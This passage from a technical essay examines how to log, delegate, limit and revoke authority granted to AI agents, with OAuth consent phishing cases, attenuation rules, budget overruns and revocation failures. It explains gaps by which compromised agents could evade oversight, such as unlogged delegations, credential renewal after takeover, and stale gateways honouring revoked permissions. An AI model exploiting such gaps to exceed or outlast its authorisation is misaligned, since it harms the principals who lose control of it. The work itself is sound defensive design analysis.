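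Administrators can check each consent as it happens or review a list of existing grants. To check consents as they happen, security software searches for the "Consent to application" event that Microsoft's systems log whenever someone approves an app. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Illicit Consent Grant via Registered Application* runs every five minutes and raises a medium-severity alert when it finds values it has not seen before. Detection.FYI's *M365 Identity OAuth Illicit Consent Grant by Rare Client and User* looks for rare pairings of app and user. Both rules detect novelty, so they raise the same alert when an employee is the first to approve an app, whether the app is useful or malicious.

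Rules that also consider scope are more selective. Besides its alert for full mailbox access, Microsoft suggests an alert for previously unknown apps that ask for offline access, which lets an app keep its access when the user isn't using it. Microsoft expects such requests to be rare. An agent that works overnight needs this permission, so the rule will probably produce more false alarms as companies adopt agents.

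For the second method, Microsoft added an inventory of Salesforce apps to its Defender security product in 2026. The inventory lists each app's scopes and identifies apps that have powerful permissions or that nobody has used for a long time, such as 90 days. It also gives each app a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how sensitive its permissions are, its pattern of use and its behaviour. Only the permissions come from the grant, so a grant log alone could not produce the score.

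There is little evidence about how much these audits find. Microsoft observes that companies seldom remove apps they created for temporary use, but it does not report how many unused or overprivileged apps its inventory finds, or how many prove malicious. It is therefore hard to judge how many harmless grants an administrator must review to find a malicious one.

Cost also limits who can audit grants. In April 2024, Directions on Microsoft (2024) warned that Microsoft's tools for logging and investigating OAuth apps required its E5 licence across the whole organisation, which excluded customers who couldn't or wouldn't pay for it. A public grant log would at least give those customers the list of grants.

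Two other controls work before the grant exists. The first is publisher verification, in which a developer proves its business identity and the consent screen marks the app as verified. This makes it harder for a stranger to pass off an app as Google's. But Salesloft, Klue and Context.ai are real companies, and checking their identity would not have protected their tokens. Microsoft also disclosed in January 2023 that attackers had obtained the mark by posing as real companies when they enrolled in its partner programme.

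The second control limits what employees may approve by themselves. Detection.FYI recommends Microsoft's admin consent workflow, which turns an employee's approval into a request to an administrator. A similar setting at Vercel would have sent the "Allow All" grant to an administrator who could refuse it. It would have done little against Midnight Blizzard, which already controlled an app that could grant permissions.

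### Who can recognise a grant that the user approved?

A domain owner can spot a forged certificate in a log because it isn't on the list of certificates the owner ordered. A phished consent passes the same check. If Ana gets an alert to confirm that she approved Conference Planner, she will correctly answer yes. To catch the phishing, she would have to reconsider her decision using the same name and description that persuaded her the first time.

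A user would be more likely to spot a malicious app if the alert told her something new, such as that the app is two days old, that only three other people use it, or that it has downloaded 4,000 of her messages since yesterday. A public log of grants could supply the first two facts, but the third, the most alarming, has to come from a record of actions.

Someone the attacker didn't deceive may also judge the grant better. An administrator at Ana's company can check whether Conference Planner is on the list of approved software. Like the domain owner, the administrator only has to ask whether the organisation ordered this, and Vercel could have asked the same about AI Office Suite. This works only if the company keeps such a list and its employees seldom need anything that isn't on it. It also doesn't protect Ana's private accounts, which have no administrator.

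When an app impersonates a known product, the product's owner can best judge whether the app is genuine. Google knew that the "Google Docs" app was not its own, and Salesforce could have recognized a fake Data Loader. If companies could search a log by app name, they could look for impostors much as domain owners look for forged certificates. This would miss attackers who invent a name, such as "Conference Planner", because no company owns the name and would search for it.

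### From private audits to a public log

These incidents support part of the case for recording grants. Software can use grant records to flag excessive permissions, unfamiliar apps and new approvers without reading anyone's mail. At Microsoft and Vercel, such a warning could have come before attackers took the data. Complete records also speed up the response. Google could revoke the worm's access everywhere because it had recorded every account that approved the app.

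But the administrators who read these private lists know which software their company uses, can often compare grants with activity, and can revoke access themselves. A stranger who noticed the "Allow All" entry in a public log could only have reported it to Vercel. The incidents provide no evidence that outsiders would catch attacks by reading grants, because no outsider had a list to read.

These cases also don't show what happens when the issuer's own records are unreliable, as DigiNotar's were. Nothing in the published investigations suggests that Google, Microsoft or Salesforce left a grant out of their records, so companies could have found even the malicious grants in their own administration consoles. None of these attackers needed to create tokens without the issuer's knowledge, because they could deceive a user or steal from a supplier instead.

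Publishing the grants would also have helped attackers choose which supplier to target, since anyone could have counted the entries and seen that Drift had access to hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts.

Vercel's response to its own incident exposed much less. On 19 April it published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth app and urged Google administrators to check for it. The app had hundreds of users across many organisations, and each organisation could search its private list of grants without telling anyone what it found. A public register of apps, listing their developers, the scopes they request and any warnings about them, could make such checks routine while keeping the grants private. The warnings would still depend on someone discovering the theft, which in this case happened about a month after Context.ai had stopped the break-in.

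## What can the log see when agents delegate to other agents?

The log entry for Ana's card grant ruled out *sub-delegation*, in which an agent passes some of its authority to another agent. Suppose she makes a new grant that allows it, because she needs posters printed and delivered to the conference in Lisbon. The work goes through three agents, each run by a different company:

1. Ana authorises a planner to order goods and book deliveries, for up to €600, until 31 December.
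2. The planner authorises a purchasing agent to order printing and book its delivery, for up to €400, until 11 December.
3. The purchasing agent authorises a courier-booking agent to book a courier, for up to €60, until 9 December.

Ana made only the first grant. Whether the other two reach a log depends on how the agents pass authority on.

### The attenuation rule

Each grant in this chain is narrower than the one before it. The rule that requires this is called *attenuation*:

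```
scope(child)           ⊆  scope(parent)
expiry(child)          ≤  expiry(parent)
spending limit(child)  ≤  spending limit(parent)
depth(child)           =  depth(parent) + 1, up to a fixed maximum
```

The symbol ⊆ means that the parent may do everything the child may do. Depth counts the steps from the first grant, so the planner is at 0 and the courier-booking agent at 2. If Ana set the maximum at 2, the courier-booking agent could not delegate any further.

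A child's credential also has to repeat its parent's restrictions. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) treats a missing restriction as no restriction. If the courier-booking agent's token left out the spending limit, the courier company would have to reject it, even though the purchasing agent's token contains one.

The rule is easy to get wrong. Sharif's version for Agent PKI covers scope, spending and depth but leaves out expiry, so a child's certificate could outlast its parent's. Sharif's draft also requires a "strict subset" of the parent's capabilities in one place but only a subset in another. Under the strict requirement, an agent with a single permission could never pass it on.

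### Delegation through an issuer

In some designs, an issuer approves every delegation. OAuth's token exchange extension works this way. The planner sends its token to the authorization server and asks for a narrower one for the purchasing agent, and the server checks the request before issuing the new token. That token can list the earlier agents in the chain, but Asor points out that services treat the list as history and base their decisions on the current agent.

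*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Alibaba, Cisco and the identity provider Okta, proposes a stronger record. The authorization server signs a record of each delegation and puts the whole series into the new token. The delegating agent should sign too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a delegation on its own. The server must also check that each delegation narrows the authority. The draft's own example breaks this rule, because agent A gives agent B permission for shopping-cart operations only, and B then gives agent C permission to check inventory.

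These OAuth designs leave a record with the authorization server, which could publish it but doesn't have to. Agent PKI does require publication. The parent asks the certificate authority (CA) for a certificate for the child, and the CA checks the attenuation rule, logs the certificate and issues it. The child's certificate contains a hash of its parent's, so a monitor could use the log to reconstruct the whole tree of agents. (The flaw described earlier, that adding the log's timestamp changes a certificate's hash, would break these links too.)

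Ana's chain would still be a problem for Agent PKI because the three agents in the chain belong to different companies, and each company's CA can certify only its own agents. Sharif's delegation procedure mentions only one CA and does not specify how a second would check what the purchasing agent may pass on. McGuinness's signed receipts are meant for tokens that cross between issuers, but they may cover only the most recent steps. They also show which agents took part but do not prove what scope each one had.

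Logging every delegation would make the grant log much larger. Without delegation, a million agents would produce an estimated 100,000 grant entries a day. If each agent created ten sub-agents a day, the log would gain another 10 million entries a day, a fifth as many as a log of every action would gain.

### Delegation without an issuer

In the other family, the holder of a token narrows it without contacting anyone. *Macaroons*, which date from 2014, do this with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key. Suppose Ana's bank issued the planner's token as a macaroon, using a secret key k:

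```
s0 = HMAC(k,  grant id)            the bank gives s0 to the planner
s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most €400")      the planner gives s1 to the purchasing agent
s2 = HMAC(s1, "couriers only")     the purchasing agent gives s2 to the courier-booking agent
```

Each agent also passes on the grant id and the list of restrictions. The purchasing agent can add a restriction by hashing again, but it can't remove the €400 limit because it never received s0 and can't compute it from s1. When the bank receives the token, it repeats the calculation from k and compares the resulting hash with the one it received.

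A service needs k to check a macaroon, and anyone with k can also forge one. This is acceptable inside one bank, but not when the services belong to a printer, a courier and a dozen other suppliers. *Biscuit* tokens use public-key signatures instead, so any service can check a token without being able to create one.

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes an Agent Identity Protocol that builds on Biscuit and is separate from Fane's protocol of the same name. In its "chained" mode, each holder adds a signed block that names the next agent, narrows the scope and gives a reason for the delegation. In the paper's tests, services rejected all 100 attempts to widen a scope. Services also reject an empty reason, but an agent could enter any text.

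The chains are short and quick to check. Prakash measured two implementations, one in Python and one in Rust:

| Delegations in the chain | Token size (bytes) | Time to check (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444–520 | 0.11–0.19 |
| 1 | 832–940 | 0.18–0.29 |
| 3 | 1,512–1,696 | 0.32–0.52 |
| 5 | 2,196–2,448 | 0.45–0.75 |

In ten runs with a real language model, delegating a task from one agent to another took 2.7 seconds on average, including 2.4 milliseconds to handle the tokens. Prakash did not measure the same task with an OAuth server approving the delegation, but a server that took 100 milliseconds would add less than 4%, so speed alone is a weak reason to delegate without the issuer. Stronger reasons are that agents can keep delegating when the issuer is offline, and that companies without a common issuer can still check each other's tokens.

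Several Internet-Drafts would bring offline attenuation to OAuth, including Asor's, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026). Niyikiza's draft states that the authorization server does not need to store or track the tokens that agents derive. A log fed by that server would contain Ana's grant to the planner but nothing about the other two agents.

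Agents could report their own delegations. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026), for example, makes recording the chain on a blockchain optional. Honest agents might report their delegations, but a compromised one would have no reason to. If services refused any chain with an unlogged step, every delegation would have to wait for the log, and agents could no longer delegate offline. Services could instead report each chain when they first receive it, but Ana would then learn of a sub-agent only after it had acted.

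### What the first grant guarantees

Even without the later steps, Ana can infer some limits on every agent in the chain from her entry. The purchasing agent's scope lies within the planner's, and the courier-booking agent's lies within the purchasing agent's, so none of them may read her mail, place an order after 31 December or hold a spending limit above €600. This remains true if a malicious web page takes control of one of them, and Ana doesn't need to know that the courier-booking agent exists.

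The guarantee depends on services checking every link. A courier company that checks only the last token could accept one that grants more than its parent token. The entry must also list everything the first agent can pass on. *L3M* (2026) describes a system in which a new agent also receives its parent's references to stored items, which the parent's recorded grant does not list, so the first agent's recorded grant is no longer an upper limit on what agents one level down can access. Ana's entry would have the same gap if the planner could share its own mailbox with the agents it creates.

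### Who holds the authority, and how many agents have it?

The entry names the planner but not the agents it delegated authority to. Even the full chain might not identify them, because in Prakash's protocol a short-lived sub-agent can use its public key as its name without registering. A reader could then see that a key had received authority but not which company was behind it. The first grant can reduce this uncertainty by restricting delegation to agents from named organisations, which Prakash's policy language allows.

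The entry also doesn't show how many agents there are. Asor's format limits the length of a chain but not the number of children each agent may create. With a maximum depth of five and ten children per agent, one log entry could cover 111,110 descendants.

Delegating doesn't take any authority away from the parent either. When Niyikiza posted the draft to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June 2026, a reader named Neil objected that the parent's token stays valid and asked what would stop an agent further down from reusing it. The draft guards against this by requiring whoever presents a token to sign the request with the matching private key, and the purchasing agent doesn't have the planner's key. But the planner can still use its own token, so its limit is still €600 after it passes on €400.

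### Three agents and one budget

Suppose the planner creates three purchasing agents, one each for posters, a display stand and furniture. It has no prices yet, so it gives each agent a €400 limit. All three tokens follow the attenuation rule, because €400 is less than €600. The printer then bills Ana €380, the stand supplier €390 and the furniture company €350. Each supplier has checked a valid chain, but Ana owes €1,120 on a €600 grant.

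The attenuation rule compares each child with its parent. A shared budget needs a rule about the sum:

```
attenuation:    each child's limit ≤ 600
                400, 400 and 400 all pass

shared budget:  sum of the children's limits + what the parent keeps ≤ 600
                400 + 400 + 400 + 600 = 1,800, which fails
```

If all the payments went through Ana's bank, it could count them against her original grant and stop at €600, but separate suppliers have no shared count. Some token formats don't even limit the total for one agent. In Prakash's protocol, the service checks that the stated budget is not negative but doesn't track what the agent has spent. Niyikiza's tokens can limit the amount of each order but not the number of orders, so an agent with a €400 limit could place five €400 orders.

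If the log contained every delegation, a monitor could add up the three limits, as it could for grants Ana made herself. With offline attenuation, it would find only one entry, for €600.

Dividing the budget is safer than copying it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets, represents a budget as an object that a program can split or hand over but not duplicate. After giving €400 to one agent, the planner would have €200 left for the others. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, similarly reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget. It also requires the human principal to sign every sub-agent's certificate, so each delegation would produce a signed grant that a log could include.

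Dividing the budget correctly still doesn't prevent every overrun. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe a failure that would look like this with Ana's money:

1. The planner gives agents A and B €300 each.
2. B spends its €300 on a display stand.
3. A sends the printer €300, but the confirmation gets lost.
4. The planner assumes that A has failed, takes back the €300 and gives it to B.
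5. B spends it at another printer.
6. A's original payment goes through, so the agents have spent €900.

The planner never allocated more than €600. Zhu and Wang propose treating the money as spent until the service confirms that the payment did not happen, however long that takes. Zhou and Zhang point out that retries are also riskier with agents than with ordinary software. A service can recognise a repeated order by its identifier, but an agent might respond to a timeout by changing the order or splitting it in two, and the service would then treat it as new.

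Zhu and Wang also prove that, in any such system, two agents that can't communicate can't both be free to spend the same remaining €200 without risking an overrun. Either they contact something that keeps a common count, or someone divides the money in advance. Dividing it has a drawback too, because an agent with €200 can't pay for a €250 print job even if the others have spent nothing.

### Grants from two principals

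An agent can also receive authority from several people. Suppose Ana and her colleague Ben use the same assistant. Ana lets it read her confidential client list, and Ben lets it send email to anyone from his account. Each grant looks reasonable on its own, but together they let the assistant email Ana's client list to a competitor. The assistant's total authority is the union of the two scopes, so neither log entry is an upper limit on what it can do.

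If Ana searched the log for her own name, she would find only her grant. A monitor that searched for the assistant's key could find both Ana's and Ben's grants, as long as both were logged and the assistant used the same key for each. If Ben's permission reached the assistant through an offline chain, the log would show only the first agent in that chain.

Stricter token checks would not solve this. Niyikiza's format ties each child token to one parent, and services check each request against a single chain. The assistant therefore can't combine Ana's spending limit with Ben's to make one large purchase, or present work for Ben as part of Ana's task. But it can read the list under Ana's grant, then send the e-mail under Ben's, and both requests pass.

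A related problem arises with budgets when two chains of delegation lead back to the same person. If the courier-booking agent receives €60 from the purchasing agent and €60 directly from the planner, it may have €120 to spend, or it may have the same €60 counted twice. Zhu and Wang allow an agent to add such amounts only if they come from separate parts of the original budget.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes tracking agents' actions across a whole session, with ceilings on things such as irreversible effects and combining different domains. The system checks every proposed action against these ceilings, so it needs a running record of actions as well as the grants.

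### Withdrawing a grant and everything below it

If Ana withdraws the planner's grant, the purchasing and courier-booking agents should lose their authority too. This is called *cascade revocation*. In Agent PKI, a child's certificate contains only a hash of its parent's certificate, so the CA keeps an index of every parent's children. When it revokes the planner's certificate, it uses the index to find and revoke all the descendants. Sharif requires the CA's online status service to show these revocations within a second.

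A chained token contains all the earlier grants, so a service can check each one against a list of revoked grants. Asor's draft works this way, so Ana could cut off the whole tree without knowing which agents were in it. But she couldn't cut off only the courier-booking agent, because the log has no identifier for its token. She also wouldn't know which companies to ask about orders already under way.

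Cascades are harder when agents have several parents. Suppose Ben's purchasing agent uses the same courier-booking agent to ship his own parcels, charging them to their employer's courier account, as Ana's does. If Ana withdraws her grant, the courier-booking agent should keep its access to that account because Ben's grant still supports it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct result for cases where one valid chain is enough:

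```
agents that lose authority = reach(all grants) − reach(all grants except the revoked one)
```

Here "reach" means the set of agents connected to a principal by at least one unbroken chain for that permission. The courier-booking agent is in both sets, so it loses nothing.

Simpler methods of revoking authority often gave the wrong result in the paper's tests, which used 25 combinations of agent workflows and inputs. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one parent. Revoking everything below the withdrawn grant wrongly cut off some agents for 47% of grants on average. Stopping at the boundary of one organisation wrongly left some agents with authority for 62%. The researchers built these workflows themselves, so the percentages don't show how common the errors are in practice.

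Withdrawing several grants at once can also go wrong. If Ana and Ben both withdraw, a program that checks each withdrawal on its own will find another valid chain each time and leave the courier-booking agent's access in place. The program must remove both grants before searching for surviving chains.

For 2,000 agents, finding the ones that lose authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took less than half a second. Collecting that evidence is harder, because it requires signed lists that a log of first grants does not contain. Each agent's operator has to sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted, and the participating organisations have to sign a list of all the agents with authority.

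When one of an agent's grants ends, the agent may still have authority through another grant and unfinished work under the one that ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) requires such an agent to switch explicitly to the surviving grant, and the system then has to account for any work the agent had already started. If the courier-booking agent ordered a van for Ana's posters before she withdrew her grant, the van may still arrive, and the agent must not charge it to Ben's grant.

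## Would short-lived credentials make logging and revocation unnecessary?

Revoking authority means working out which agents should lose it and then informing every service that accepts their credentials. Certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers have never found a good way to do the second, and lately they have relied more on shorter certificate lifetimes. If an agent's credential lasted only an hour, Ana might not need to revoke it, and logging it might seem pointless too.

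### How a service learns of a revocation

In the oldest method, each certificate authority signs a revocation list of the certificates it has withdrawn, and browsers download it. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) counts about 3,000 such lists, 300 MB in total, which a browser would have to keep downloading to stay current. Chrome instead ships a hand-picked selection that covers about 1% of the four million revoked certificates.

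With an online status check, the browser asks the CA whether a certificate has been revoked. This tells the CA which site the user is visiting, which is why Let's Encrypt switched its service off. The check is also slow, with a median delay of 100 milliseconds in Mozilla's measurements. The worst problem is that the CA may not answer. Browsers have mostly accepted the certificate anyway when this happens, because otherwise an outage at a CA would take down its customers' sites. But this means an attacker who can intercept traffic can use a revoked certificate by blocking the check. Sharif instead has services refuse agents when the status server is unreachable, so anyone who takes that server offline can stop the agents.

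Token status lists, a newer OAuth method, make the list much smaller. Each credential contains the address of a list and a position in it, and the list holds one bit per credential, 0 for valid and 1 for revoked. A million credentials fit into 125 kB before compression. The service downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which agent has just arrived. But the service works from an old copy between downloads, so if it fetches the list hourly, an agent can keep acting for up to an hour after Ana withdraws the grant. The issuer also controls every bit and could turn a 1 back into a 0 without anyone noticing.

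Firefox now checks for revoked certificates with a method that depends on Certificate Transparency (CT). Mozilla puts every revoked certificate that appears in CT logs into a filter, a compact structure for testing whether a certificate is in a set. A filter this small would normally flag some valid certificates by mistake. The logs also list the valid certificates, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them with a second filter. Firefox downloads about 300 kB a day and checks certificates locally. A complete log of grants would make the same method possible for agents, although Firefox's 12-hour update cycle would be too slow for many of them.

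### What a revocation log adds

A log of revocations can settle disputes about when a grant was revoked. Suppose Ana revokes the card grant at 9:00 on 12 December, the agent books another hotel room at 10:00, and the bank claims that it received her revocation at noon. An inclusion proof for an entry timestamped 9:00 would refute the bank's claim. The log also prevents the issuer from quietly erasing a revocation.

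An append-only log cannot, by itself, prove that no revocation exists. It keeps entries in order of arrival, so a revocation of Ana's grant could be anywhere after the grant. To rule one out, a service has to read every later entry or trust someone who has. A tree of revoked grants, sorted by grant id, would make this easier. Suppose Ana's grant id begins with 4f, and two neighbouring entries in the tree begin with 4b and 52. Her grant is then not in the tree, and inclusion proofs for those two entries are enough to show it. But somebody has to check that the operator sorted the tree correctly, and the proof holds only for the moment when the operator signed it, so a service that relies on yesterday's tree will miss a revocation made this morning.

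Even a correctly logged revocation may fail to stop the agent. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) built a system in which eight gateways checked agents' calls to file and database services. Two relay servers each passed revocations to four of the gateways. They cut one relay off from its gateways and then revoked the agents' authority. Both relays confirmed storing the revocation, yet 112 of 225 later calls went through because four gateways still held the old permission.

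The researchers had assigned those 112 calls to the four gateways in advance, so the result doesn't measure how often revocations fail in practice. They also tested an agent that chose each step itself. After the revocation, stale gateways let through 344 of its calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases. When the revocation reached every gateway, the gateways refused all 31 of its later calls. To know that a revocation has worked, the issuer therefore needs confirmation from every gateway and evidence that the effects have stopped.

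### Letting credentials expire

A service needs only a clock to reject an expired credential. The four gateways that missed the revocation could have stopped the agents by themselves once the permission ran out. After a theft, the thief can use a credential for at most

```
exposure = the shorter of:  time until services enforce a revocation
                            remaining lifetime of the credential
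```

The table assumes that nobody revokes the credential and that the thief charges €2,000 a day, as in the earlier example of forged hotel bookings.

| Lifetime of the credential | Largest loss after a theft | Renewals per year, if the agent renews halfway |
|---|---|---|
| One year | €730,000 | 2 |
| 47 days | €94,000 | 16 |
| Six days (160 hours) | €13,300 | 110 |
| One hour | €83 | 17,520 |

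A thief can still steal data with a credential that expires after an hour. The intruder at Cloudflare copied the company's support cases in just over three minutes.

In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers set the rules for public certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of these certificates from 398 days to 47. Nobody voted against the change, and five CAs abstained. The limit falls to 200 days on 15 March 2026, 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029 (Unmitigated Risk, 2025).

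CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) gives two main reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes. A certificate describes the facts on the day a certificate authority (CA) issued it, and becomes less reliable as domains change hands or other people get hold of keys. Revocation also works badly. CAs must revoke certain certificates within 24 hours but have not consistently done so, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

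Let's Encrypt already offers anyone who asks a certificate that lasts only 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days, but it will reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028.

Fina, a small Croatian CA that Windows trusted but Chrome and Firefox did not, wrongly issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's encrypted DNS service. Two of them, issued in May 2025, were still valid on 3 September, when someone reported them on a public mailing list. Unmitigated Risk argues that limiting such certificates to a few days would have reduced the exposure from months to days. The CT logs also held other certificates that Fina had wrongly issued. Shorter lifetimes would have made each one expire sooner, but they would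 not have revealed that Fina kept issuing them.

Short-lived certificates still go into the logs. Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* links to the certificate's log entry. Without logs, an intruder like the one who broke into DigiNotar could get around short lifetimes by forging a series of six-day certificates, each starting when the previous one expires. Browsers would accept each in turn, and nobody outside the certificate authority could see how many were left.

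### Sigstore's ten-minute certificates

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, issues certificates that last only ten minutes. A developer signs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new key to that account. The developer's computer signs the release and then discards the key, so there is very little to steal or revoke.

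Yet Sigstore relies heavily on logs. People may install a release months after the certificate has expired, so their software needs evidence that the developer signed the release within those ten minutes. Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures, has usually provided that evidence, and a second log lists the certificates. If someone takes over a developer's account for a minute and signs malware, the signature will be valid, and the unexpected log entry may be the first sign of the attack.

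The credential that the bank accepted for Ana's hotel on 7 December will also have expired weeks before January. If she disputes the €580 charge then, the bank will have to show what authority the agent had on the day of the payment, and a log entry for the grant would still exist. Rekor, however, records more than a grant log would. It has an entry for every signature, so it is a public action log for a single kind of action.

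### Who controls renewal?

Expiry works against a thief who has one credential and can't get the next, but it does little about a grant that Ana should never have made. If she approves the malicious Conference Planner app, its access token may expire within the hour, but the app can use its refresh token to get another.

An attacker who takes over the agent itself may also be able to keep renewing its credentials. To renew a certificate in Agent PKI, the agent presents its current certificate and fresh evidence about its model and software. Malware on the agent's computer might well pass this check, because the real model and software are still there. The principal is not involved in the renewal, so the attacker would keep access until the grant ends or someone withdraws it. For Ana's card grant, that access could last more than three weeks, however short-lived the credentials are.

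The web's rules address a similar problem with a second limit, on how long a certificate authority may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain. This limit is now 200 days and will eventually fall to 10 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). Without it, a former owner could keep renewing a certificate for a domain that now belongs to someone else.

A CA can repeat a domain check automatically, but the equivalent for an agent would be to ask the principal again, since only Ana can say whether she still wants the agent. If her bank asked every hour, she would soon approve without reading, but if it asked only once a month, an attacker who obtained the credential could use it for most of that month.

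Short lifetimes make it easier to act on her answer. Once Ana withdraws the grant, the issuer stops renewing the credential, and within an hour every service that checks expiry dates will refuse the agent. The issuer doesn't have to send anyone a list. But Ana still has to find out that something is wrong, and a log of grants could help.

### One grant, 1,180 credentials

Ana's card grant ran from the morning of 7 December to the end of the month. If the agent used one-hour credentials and renewed them every half hour, it would need about 1,180 of them, all with the same scope. Because Ana made only one decision, she needs only one log entry to judge it.

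A log could therefore hold the grant and leave the credentials out:

1. The issuer logs the grant and receives the log's timestamp.
2. Each credential carries a copy of the grant, the timestamp and its own expiry time, an hour away.
3. The service checks the timestamp, and checks that the credential's scope and dates fall within the grant.

Under this design, an intruder with the issuer's signing key could still make extra credentials under Ana's real grant without adding anything to the log. The grant's scope would limit what the intruder could do with them. Services could block these credentials by requiring proof that the caller holds the agent key named in the grant, which the intruder doesn't have. But the agent would then have to keep the same key for as long as the grant lasts, which would make that key more useful to a thief.

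A log of grants would also not show that an issuer had kept renewing credentials after a revocation, whether through a fault or on purpose, while a log of credentials would. Without a credential log, only the services that received the late credentials would have evidence of the renewals, and they may have no reason to check the dates against the grant log.

### The volume of renewals

Agent PKI closes these gaps by logging every credential. If the agents run all day with the default settings, this produces

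```
24 hours / 0.5 hours     = 48 entries per agent per day
48 × 1,000,000 agents    = 48 million entries per day
```

The web's CAs together issued about 444,000 certificates an hour in June 2025, according to figures in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). That is 10.7 million a day, less than a quarter of the number of credentials the million agents would produce. The log of credentials would be almost as long as the log of every agent action, an estimated 50 million entries a day, and 480 times as long as the log of grants.

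At 1,000 bytes an entry, the log would grow by 17.5 TB a year. Storing this would cost under $500 a month at the price assumed earlier, but a monitor would have to download 48 GB a day to look for one forged entry. Sharif recommends credential lifetimes from five minutes to 24 hours. The longest would cut the volume to 2 million entries a day, and the shortest would raise it to 576 million.

### Issuing credentials in batches

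The web faces a similar increase. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that if all certificates lasted seven days, CAs would issue about 17 million an hour. Merkle Tree Certificates would make this cheaper by turning the log into the means of issuance:

1. The CA checks a request and adds an entry to its own log.
2. At short intervals, for example every two seconds, the CA signs the new state of the log. These signatures cover all the entries added since the last round.
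3. Outside cosigners check that the CA has only added entries, and sign as well. Some also keep a full copy of the log.
4. The CA combines the entry, an inclusion proof and the signatures into a certificate.

A certificate that isn't in the log can't pass the browser's check, because the proof is part of the certificate.

For the million agents, each two-second batch would contain about 1,100 credentials. The CA signs up to three times per batch, so it would make at most about 130,000 signatures a day instead of 48 million. Each credential's inclusion proof would have 11 hashes, or 352 bytes.

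Agents would benefit less from the design's other saving. Browsers can download selected log states, called landmarks, in advance and then accept certificates that contain a proof of about 736 bytes and no signatures. By comparison, a single signature that resists quantum computers takes at least 2,420 bytes in the schemes the draft considers. But the draft's example has one landmark an hour, and an agent with a one-hour credential replaces it after thirty minutes, which may be before the next landmark appears. With a landmark every minute, a service would need to store only about 4 kB per CA, but it would have to fetch an update every minute, and avoiding such frequent updates was one of the main attractions of expiry.

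Batching doesn't reduce the number of log entries either. Each certificate still has its own entry, though a smaller one that contains a hash instead of the public key and has no signature. Benjamin and colleagues limit the log's size by letting CAs prune entries some time after they expire. If a CA kept entries for six months, as in the draft's example, the million agents' log would level off at about 8.8 billion entries. Ana could still prove an older grant if she had kept her certificate with its proof and signatures, but she could no longer search the log for an old forgery.

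The draft lets browsers refuse whole ranges of entries by number, including entries the CA has failed to publish. With numbered entries, browsers could have refused everything DigiNotar issued after its break-in and kept accepting the older certificates while site owners replaced them. The draft adds no new way to revoke a single certificate.

Merkle Tree Certificates are still at an early stage. Valenta's *MTC experiment early results* describes a trial with 1,000 websites behind Cloudflare and half the users of a test version of Chrome. Let's Encrypt is aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a production-ready one in 2027.

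Burls adapted batch issuance to agents in a July 2026 draft, but omitted much of what would make the log useful to principals. The draft doesn't specify a way to list a log's entries, so Ana's employer could not search for agents issued in its name. A second party, the witness, signs each batch, but Burls warns that this does not stop a CA from showing different logs to different people. The draft also has no revocation mechanism. Burls suggests a CA could leave an agent out of the next batch, so the agent's authority lapses when the current batch expires, but lists this only as a possible extension.

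An issuer could log grants publicly and keep credentials in private batches. It would log Ana's card grant, either in full or in a form that protects her privacy, and publish only the root hash of each batch. A batch every two seconds would produce 43,200 hashes a day, however many agents there are. The issuer could not change the credentials in a batch after publishing its root hash, and Ana could ask for all those issued under her grant, with proofs. But she would have to trust that the issuer had shown her every one.

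## Would principals check the grants issued in their name?

A grant log, like Certificate Transparency (CT), protects people only if someone reads the entries and objects to the false ones. Even an expert can miss a false entry for a long time.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, for example, the Croatian certificate authority (CA) Fina wrongly issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's DNS service at 1.1.1.1 and submitted them to public CT logs. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Fina said it had been testing its systems and had entered the wrong addresses. Fina revoked five within an hour, but the other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months.

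Cloudflare operates a CT log, as well as a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. It still needed outsiders to tell it about its own:

1. On 1 September 2025, someone posted about a certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.
2. On 2 September, Cloudflare received a report through its programme for security flaws, but misjudged it.
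3. Early on 3 September, a second report arrived the same way, and Cloudflare misjudged that too.
4. Later that morning, Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list about three certificates that were still valid. Cloudflare replied within 35 minutes of seeing the news on a mailing list, and Fina revoked the last certificates the next morning.

Cloudflare lists three failures of its own. Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses. Even with those alerts, its filters would not have been good enough, and it manages too many names for staff to review every new certificate by hand. It had also not turned on alerts for all its domains because they were too noisy. An employer whose staff authorise agents all day would have the same trouble finding one false grant among thousands of genuine ones.

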